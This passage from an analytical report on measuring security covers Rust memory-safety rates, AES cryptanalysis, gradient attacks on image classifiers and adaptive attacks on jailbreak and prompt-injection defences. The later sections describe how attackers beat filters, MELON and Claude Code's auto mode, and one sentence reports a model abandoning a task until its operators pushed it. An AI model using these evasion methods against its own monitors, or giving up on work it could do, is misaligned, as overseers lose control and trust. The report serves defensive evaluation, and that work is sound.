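The upper bound is about 4.7 events in 5 million lines, or 0.95 per million. If Android's developers had found no flaws, the bound would have been 3 events, or 0.6 per million lines. The bound of 0.95 is nearly five times the measured rate of 0.2, but still about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++.

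Google's figure for C and C++ is approximate and looks high. It implies about one memory-safety vulnerability per thousand lines, but the NCSC cites an industry average of about one defect of any kind per thousand lines, so the two organizations probably count differently. Even if Google's figure were ten times too high, the gap between the languages would still be about a hundredfold.

### What distorts the counts

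The Poisson bound accounts only for chance variation in the number of flaws people find. That number also depends on how hard they look and what tools they use.

A rise in reported flaws can reflect a better searcher rather than worse software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran several of Anthropic's AI models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The older model Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

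Counts can also fall because earlier searchers found the easy flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that earlier AI tools led to more bug fixes than Mythos did. The maintainer considers this natural because the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Christey described a similar pattern in 2007, in which researchers first report a product's obvious flaws and later flaws increasingly take expert analysis to find.

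The age of code also affects how many flaws have been found in it. Much of Android's Rust code is only a few years old, and serious flaws can stay hidden for much longer. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested intensively. But developers have had more time to repair old C and C++ code, so comparing it with new Rust code does not always favour Rust.

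Undiscovered flaws would have to be extremely common to overturn Android's result. If developers had found only one in a hundred of the memory-safety flaws in its Rust code, the upper bound would be about 95 per million lines. That is still less than a tenth of the figure for C and C++, which also excludes undiscovered flaws.

Rankings can change because their compilers classify the data differently. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that earlier lists merged many narrow weaknesses into broader ones, but the 2025 list kept the more specific labels. Heap-based buffer overflow, for example, gained its own entry, separate from the broader "out-of-bounds write". Out-of-bounds write fell from second place to fifth, which let SQL injection move up to second. SQL injection records also rose by almost 1,000, but MITRE attributes such increases partly to the overall growth in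 CVE records and to gaps in the previous year's labelling.

Public counts also leave out undisclosed flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. Only 88 had become public advisories, so a count of advisories would have missed about 95 per cent of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings.

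### What AI searches found in memory-safe code

Android's figures date from before the AI-driven searches of 2026, which tested memory-safe languages much harder. Many of the flaws they found were unrelated to memory. In *rust-in-peace*, Sergei G (2026) reports 63 findings in Rust projects, each confirmed with a working demonstration. They included crashes, inputs that made programs extremely slow, ordinary logic errors and some faults involving unsafe code.

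A similar result came from a conventional audit of a Rust rewrite of coreutils, the basic Unix commands for tasks such as copying and deleting files. Arthur reports in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that the audit led to 44 CVEs in April 2026. None was a classic memory-safety flaw such as a buffer overflow or use-after-free.

According to the Rust blog corrode, the largest group of flaws came from programs that check a file path in one step and act on it in another. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace part of the path with a link, so that the program changes a different file. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older GNU versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files. Coopersmith notes in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* that a second round of the audit found 40 more issues. Eliminating memory-safety flaws from a program can therefore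 still leave many others.

AI searches found memory-safety flaws too. *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to look for them in widely used Rust libraries. To avoid false alarms, Davidoff had the model write a test for each suspected bug and run it under Miri, a tool that detects when a Rust program breaks the language's rules. The search found dozens of issues. The most serious was an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder, which occurred only on 32-bit systems with very large images. Davidoff had missed it when he earlier tested the same library with random inputs.

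Carlini and colleagues report a potentially more serious flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program cloud companies use to separate customers who share a computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in an unsafe operation and let a malicious customer's machine write outside its permitted memory. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host computer, but Mythos Preview did not manage to build an attack that took control of the host.

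The clearest challenge to Rust's guarantee came from Microsoft's FORGE Lab in November 2026. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that the lab's AI system found several memory-safety bugs in the library that almost every Rust program uses. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them.

Bae traces these bugs to unsafe code that relied on something it should not have. Some of it relied on other code never panicking, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. For instance, if a panic occurs while unsafe code is halfway through rearranging a list, the clean-up that follows may free the same memory twice. Jung and colleagues' proof did not cover this kind of clean-up. Other unsafe code relied on functions supplied by the library's users, or on the underlying system, to behave correctly.

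These findings are consistent with the guarantee that Jung and colleagues proved, because it holds only if the unsafe code in libraries meets certain conditions, and here that code did not. They refute the simpler claim that a program is memory-safe whenever its own author writes only safe Rust. Such a program could still have had a memory-safety bug from the standard library, and its author would have needed the library's developers to fix it.

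## Surviving public attack: ciphers and image classifiers

Rust's guarantee rests on a proof, so when a Rust program corrupts memory, engineers know which conditions to check. No comparable proof exists for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that web browsers, Wi-Fi networks and bank cards use. Engineers trust AES because cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than 25 years with very little success. Researchers have tested defences against adversarial examples in a similar way and broken most of them.

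### What counts as breaking AES

AES encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits under a secret key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, does this in ten rounds. A typical round replaces each byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key.

In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a report for NIST, Mouha (2021) explains that the cipher's output should be indistinguishable from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. Suppose a device proves its identity by encrypting whatever number a reader sends it. An attacker who has watched many exchanges should be no more likely to predict the next reply than someone who guesses 128 bits at random.

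An attacker can always try every key, which for AES-128 means up to 2^128 attempts. Cryptographers generally count any faster attack as a weakness, and they state how much time, data and memory it needs. Full AES-128 does not quite meet this strict standard, because biclique attacks take about 2^126 encryptions, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. At a billion billion encryptions a second, that would still take nearly three trillion years. Because cryptographers know how much work the attack takes, they can acknowledge the weakness and keep using the cipher.

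The definition also leaves some attacks out. Mouha lists one on full AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 steps, far fewer than the 2^256 needed to try every key, but the attacker needs data encrypted under several keys with a known mathematical relation. Generating keys at random prevents this. The definition also omits a more serious attack, which uses the time a program takes to run AES to learn the key. On a vulnerable system, an attacker who can measure those times may recover the key in minutes, even though the cipher itself is sound.

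### The open contest and the security margin

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It protects a cipher's users if the design leaks, and it allows outsiders to look for flaws before anyone depends on the cipher.

NIST chose AES through a public contest. It accepted 15 candidate ciphers in 1998, asked cryptographers to analyse them, and narrowed the field to five finalists (NIST, 2001). After further public analysis, it selected Rijndael, designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Each team had a good reason to look for flaws in its rivals' designs. The contest also gave later cryptographers a single target, which has not changed since.

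Cryptographers learn most from attacks on shortened versions of a cipher. When NIST chose Rijndael, the best attacks on AES-128 reached six or seven of its ten rounds, and the seven-round attack needed data for nearly every possible block. Two decades later, Mouha found that the best attacks still reached only seven rounds, leaving aside biclique attacks, which take almost as much work as trying every key. The remaining three rounds are the security margin. Cryptographers have not agreed how large a margin should be, but Mouha considers one round risky and expects that two or three may be enough for the foreseeable future.

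The attacks on seven rounds have improved without reaching an eighth round. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reports that the number of encryptions required fell from 2^116 in 2010 to 2^99 in 2013. In July 2026 they reduced it to about 2^90 with an attack that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview discovered.

The attack builds on one from 2013. The attacker prepares a huge table of the patterns that four middle rounds can produce, then guesses enough bytes of the key to undo the outer rounds and looks up the result in the table. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint of the pattern that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try all 256 values for it. The fingerprint is slow to compute, but after further optimisation the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 one.

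The attack is still far from practical. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that the attacker would need 2^105 chosen blocks encrypted under one key, which would take about 20 trillion years to transmit at a terabyte per second. Nasr and Carlini could therefore test only parts of the attack at full size, though they ran all of it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. A day after they published, Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026), which also improves on the 2013 attack and exploits the same algebraic step in the S-box.

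In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack is more significant than the attack it found. He argues that designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately remove any structure an attacker could reason about. The new attack fits this argument fairly well, since it exploits a part of AES that has a neat algebraic description, and the relation it uses no longer holds after the step that mixes bytes together.

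HAWK, a newer scheme proposed as a standard for digital signatures, did worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review in another NIST contest before Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. HAWK had a precise definition of a break, a public design and an open contest, so those conditions are not enough without a great deal of skilled attack. Aumasson would add that HAWK, like most public-key schemes, has the kind of mathematical structure that AES mostly lacks.

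### How a gradient attack works

The usual attack on an image classifier is much cheaper. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker uses the same method to adjust the image and make the loss larger:

1. Start with an image that the model labels correctly.
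2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. If any pixel has moved further from its original value than the threat model allows, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the model gives the wrong label, or for a set number of steps.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the repeated step as a formula. For a limit on how much each pixel may change, it is:

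x_(i+1) = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)))

Here x_i is the image after i steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Proj enforces the limit. The attack needs the model's internal parameters, so researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model and its defence.

### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can stop this attack by making the model's answers more stable, so that no small change produces the wrong label, or by making the gradient useless, so that the attacker fails to find changes that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many published defences only made the gradient useless.

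Some of these defences process the image in a way that has no useful gradient. For example, rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels produces a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. Because the processed image still looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence when computing the model's answer but ignored the processing step when computing the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong, but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

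Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient varied from run to run. The attackers averaged it over many runs. A third group of defences passed the image through a long series of calculations, which made the gradient vanish or become enormous. Against these, the attackers rewrote the problem so that they could search without calculating a gradient through the whole series.

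Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defences due to appear at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected the nine that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen. They reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero in four of the seven cases.

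Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Another is that the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit, and so could replace a cat with a dog. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list cannot support that conclusion.

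### Why designers missed the flaws in their own defences

By 2020 most designers were trying to break their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They got past all thirteen and reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of an undefended model. Twelve of the design teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

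The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had chosen a loss that did not measure what they wanted, so even finding its highest value could miss images that fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier papers on breaking defences, which usually presented the final attack but not how its inventors arrived at it.

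Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, adds that designers have little reason to try harder to break their own defences, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers often miss the flaws too, because each major conference received between 50 and 100 such defences and few reviewers knew how to test them. Several of the thirteen papers argued at length that their results did not come from obfuscated gradients, but Carlini says they did in every case.

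Carlini shows another such mistake in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where he attacks a defence from a top security conference. The designers' own attack, which is supposed to lower the model's accuracy, raises it from 92 per cent to about 100 per cent. When Carlini changes one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy drops to 5 per cent.

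### What adversarial training achieved

One method from ICLR 2018 has lasted. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented there, the developers look for parameters θ that make the loss small even after the worst change δ the attacker may make:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

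E is the average over the training images and ℓ is the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developers approximate it with the gradient attack described above.

Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in this method. Their attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 47 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, but this did not contradict its designers' claims. Later attacks have lowered that accuracy by only about three percentage points.

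RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks such results. Its usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, some of which do not use gradients. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when the attacker may alter each one. These are the leaderboard's figures for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8:

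| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top-ranked model, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, is almost as accurate on clean images as the undefended one. An attacker can still make it mislabel about 20 of every 100 images, in addition to the six it mislabels without an attack. Progress has also been slow. The best 2020 model on the leaderboard is 65.87 per cent accurate under attack, about eight points below the top model from four years later.

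RobustBench also records cases in which AutoAttack was too weak. One model would have ranked first with a score of 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, but a more specialised attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. Another model's score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. But for most of the leading models, nobody has found an attack that does noticeably better than AutoAttack.

### AI agents that break defences

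Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could produce these attacks. Each agent received the paper describing a defence and its code, and had to produce images that would fool the defended model. The benchmark contained 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a course on breaking defences.

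An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the course versions but only 13 per cent of the research versions. The best agent on the research code broke 21 per cent. The course versions are tidy rewrites of defences from the literature, so the messiness of the research code probably contributes a lot to the gap.

These results date from March 2025 and very likely understate what agents can do now. Sixteen months later, Nasr and Carlini, who helped create the benchmark, published the AES attack that Mythos Preview had found. If agents become reliable at breaking defences, designers could run a serious attack before publishing, and reviewers could repeat it. A failed attack by an agent would still need careful interpretation. When Anthropic first asked its model to attack AES, the model gave up on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing work, and it succeeded only after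 its operators told it to keep trying.

### What AES has that classifiers lack

In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini says that less than six years of work on symmetric ciphers led to AES, which is "basically perfect". After more than six years, researchers studying adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

This comparison slightly favours cryptography, since AES was chosen from 15 candidates and cryptographers have broken many other ciphers. But the best surviving defence for classifiers is much weaker than AES. Cryptographers would worry about an attack that recovered one key in a million with a practical amount of computation, whereas an attack that needs little computation works on about a fifth of images against the top RobustBench model.

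Image classifiers have a precise definition of a break, at least for small changes to pixels, but it covers much less of what people want than the definition for AES does. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient for security. A real attacker could also rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object.

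Designers of classifiers have also assumed a stronger attacker than Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The principle lets the defender keep a key secret, but a white-box attacker knows everything about a classifier except any random choices it makes while running. Randomised defences in effect used those choices as a key. They failed because a single altered image can fool the model under most of the possible choices, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the actual ones. By contrast, decrypting AES with a key that is wrong by one bit produces nonsense, which gives the attacker no hint that the guess was close.

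The lack of hints may be the hardest condition to reproduce in a classifier. A cipher's designers can choose operations that destroy every useful pattern and add rounds until attacks become infeasible. A classifier, however, has to preserve patterns, because similar images should usually get the same label, and developers need gradients to train it. Carlini says in his talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Defenses that obfuscated gradients hid the hints without making the model's answers more stable, and attackers found other ways to recover them.

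Researchers could create the other conditions. A contest like NIST's would direct many attackers at a few fixed defences for several years, instead of spreading them over dozens of new ones at each conference. Conferences could require working code. Of 211 suitable papers with published code, Carlini and colleagues could get the defences from only 46 running, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Carlini has also urged reviewers to accept defences with modest claims under a narrow threat model. In his experience, researchers had to claim success against every kind of attacker to get published, and such claims were almost always wrong.

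Some of this has already improved. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The code for all thirteen defences they studied was public or available on request. Carlini says in his slides that the field has learned how to evaluate defences correctly, for those who try hard, and has made surprising progress on certified robustness, which replaces attacks with mathematical guarantees. In an earlier set of slides, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he argues that researchers should measure progress by what they learn from each broken defence rather than by how much robustness they gain.

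The measured accuracy of adversarial training has hardly moved since 2018, which suggests that researchers can now estimate the strength of this kind of defence fairly well, even though the estimate is far too low to call secure. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers works. He doubts that anyone can do the same for a defence of a language model.

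## Trials of jailbreak and prompt injection defences

Carlini's doubt about language models has a practical basis, because nobody has an attack on text as dependable as the gradient attack on images. A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and replacing it may alter the model's response unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used gradient attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to write a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

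Many designers rely on static tests, which run a fixed list of published attacks against a defence. Those attacks worked on some earlier model, and the designers may have used similar ones to build the defence. Attack success rates near zero are therefore easy to get, and they are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a new attack.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks worked in more than 90 per cent of test cases against most of the defences.

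The attacks all repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how the defended system responds to each, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient attacks adapt the method for images to text.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the prompts, and training rewards it for the ones that work.
- In search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful prompts, in a process modelled on genetic mutation.
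- In an online competition, more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

None of these ideas was new. For each defence, the team chose and tuned the method it expected to work best. The percentages below are shares of test cases, and they cannot be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks differ.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
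| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
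| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks on some defences succeeded far more often in adaptive tests than in static ones. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2 per cent of the time on the static version of AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and 96 per cent of the time on the same benchmark under adaptive search. MetaSecAlign's designers had trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. Such training had already failed for image classifiers, where the method that lasted generates new attacks throughout training.

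Filters failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, such as a note about a new company policy, and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. As with the recruiter's CVs, a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

MELON defends against prompt injection by running the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions both times, the instructions for them probably came from the untrusted text. Attackers who knew this could write an injection that behaves differently in the second run, which raised their success rate from 76 to 95 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one under Kerckhoffs's principle, because MELON's design is public.

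On a shared subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it sets the combined efforts of hundreds of people against one program. Even so, a designer who tested only with the program would have missed nearly a third of these failures.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker. They did not limit computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search program had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not get. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but the defences may still have reduced the number of casual attacks.

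### The July 2026 tests of Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 cites this study and warns against relying on static benchmarks. Anthropic had just stopped using one such benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum on it for several releases. The zero in The Decoder's story comes from what Anthropic describes as an adaptive test of agents that use a web browser.

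Anthropic built 129 environments that the model had never seen in training. Each contains an attack that the agent is certain to encounter, and a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The attacker gets ten attempts in each environment. No attempt succeeded with auto mode, which combines Anthropic's probes and action classifier.

The safeguards account for most of the protection in these tests. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 when it reasoned at length before acting, and in 15 when it did not. They succeeded in 71 against Mythos 5, which is more capable in some respects, but auto mode reduced that number to zero as well. For the older Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number from 81 to one.

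The attack success rate in the coding tests is much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Gray Swan, a security company, used an attack program called Shade on 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards, 0.56 per cent of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, 0.18 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the successes were in four scenarios.

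Both figures are correct, but they apply to different attackers. The share of attempts that succeed approximates the risk from an attacker who gets one try at a randomly chosen task. For an attacker who can keep trying, the relevant figure is the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds. Nasr and colleagues' study reports rates of this second kind, so the fair comparison with their 90 per cent is 13 out of 40, or 32.5 per cent.

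The attempts were also far from independent. If each had the same 0.56 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Only 13 broke, so the successes clustered in scenarios where the model was weak.

Results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, also varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which on its own might have suggested that the model was immune. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

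### What the zero covers

With no broken scenarios out of 129, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent. Using all 1,290 attempts as n would wrongly lower the bound to 0.23 per cent, because ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent trials.

Even the bound of 2.3 per cent assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the model will face. Anthropic selected them, and nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from. The bound is best read as applying to other attacks that the same people might have produced by the same method.

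The attackers did not develop their attacks against Opus 5. Anthropic explains in its system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, that the browser attacks came from testing Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. Gray Swan likewise trained the Shade program against earlier models. Attacks often transfer between models, so this is a real test, but an attacker who wanted to break Opus 5 would practise on Opus 5, which anyone can buy access to.

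Anthropic had previously run a bug bounty that paid outsiders for successfully attacking its newest model at the time directly. When it released Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model. The published figures therefore lacked evidence from a large number of people attacking Opus 5 itself, the kind of evidence that had exposed the most failures in Nasr and colleagues' study.

### The 720 failed attempts

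Two weeks later, Anthropic published another test in which no attack succeeded, this time on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test, which Anthropic commissioned from the security company Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. A successful attempt would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

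OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same test. Attacks on it succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and no such review. The attacks could therefore work against a current model.

But the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode reduced this to none, which could easily be chance. These attacks also came from work against Opus 4.7, and newer models apparently resisted nearly all of them. The browser test is much better evidence for auto mode, because dozens of attacks succeeded there without it.

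Two other results in the same article better show how often the action classifier fails. In one study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command and asked them to approve it. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In the other, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

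Apollo's attacks show that a determined adversary can find actions that the classifier lets through. Apollo designed them to find failures, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat the probes and the classifier separately. That helps against someone who is unaware of one layer, but an adaptive attacker can search for a single attack that passes both. Nasr and colleagues did this even against several combined filters.

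In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, was impressed but asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode stops prompt injection. He agreed that it was better than asking people to approve every step, but doubted that any version of it could recognise a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

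### An outside researcher's result

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting Opus 5 to run an attacker's code in Claude Code's auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He reported success in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, using three variants that he tried five times each.

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but five tries are too few to estimate reliably how often it works. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

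The finding is consistent with both of Anthropic's results of zero. The browser test covered a different product, and both tests counted failures only among particular attacks, so another attack could still succeed. The finding also may not concern prompt injection in the strict sense. Willison (2026) added a correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* after a reader pointed out that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A company could in principle eliminate prompt injection as this report defines it and still leave its users exposed to such an attack.

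The finding contradicts some of what Anthropic's employees had said informally. Before the figures came out, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar later suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out that makes an agent dangerous. An attacker who can run code on a programmer's computer may well be able to read the programmer's files and send them elsewhere, so nobody had defeated the trifecta for Claude Code in general.

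Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web quotes his paraphrase of the company's position, which describes auto mode as a convenience backed by "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic also acknowledges at the end of its own article that auto mode relies on classifiers and does not eliminate risk. The company therefore formally describes auto mode as a mitigation, and the claim that someone had solved the problem came from headlines and conversation.

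### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

The most informative result came from Anthropic itself in September 2026. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning, with the July figures for comparison:

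| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Original attacker, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise between the first two rows probably comes mainly from a change in testing, not from the attacker. In September, Anthropic for the first time tested its models as users encounter them, with classifiers that flag requests about hacking or biological weapons. An older model, Opus 4.8, which is much easier to deceive, answers the flagged requests. In the original attacker's run, it answered 57 per cent of the valid requests meant for Opus 5.

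A safeguard against misuse by the user had therefore made the system more vulnerable to injection by a third party. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. But the effect depends on the task. On a separate benchmark of injection attacks, the system was about equally robust whether Fable 5.1 or the older model answered.

The last two rows are directly comparable, since only the attacker changed. Treating the 8,000 attempts behind the 2.68 per cent figure as independent would have given an upper limit of about 3 per cent. The true rate against the better attacker was 30 times higher. No formula could have predicted this from the first results, because the limit allows for sampling error but not for a more skilful attacker.

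Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks. As in July, it points out that real attackers, unlike this one, usually can't practise on the test scenarios or try so many times. These are fair objections to reading 90.93 per cent as the risk to a typical user, but they are weaker against the 40 out of 40 result, which shows that a working attack existed for every scenario, even with the probes on. At a success rate of 18 per cent, an attacker would need only about five or six tries on average.

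These figures do not invalidate auto mode's browser result. The September coding test included the probes but not the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so it does not show how the stronger attacker would do against both.

Fable 5.1 did better, with an attack success rate of 56.87 per cent, or 12.80 per cent with probes. The hacking classifier diverted about 64 per cent of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks without probes went through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent, but these requests were not a random sample and may have been easier to resist. The result is promising, and an attacker trained to avoid the classifier would be a better test.

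### Jailbreaks and classifier safeguards

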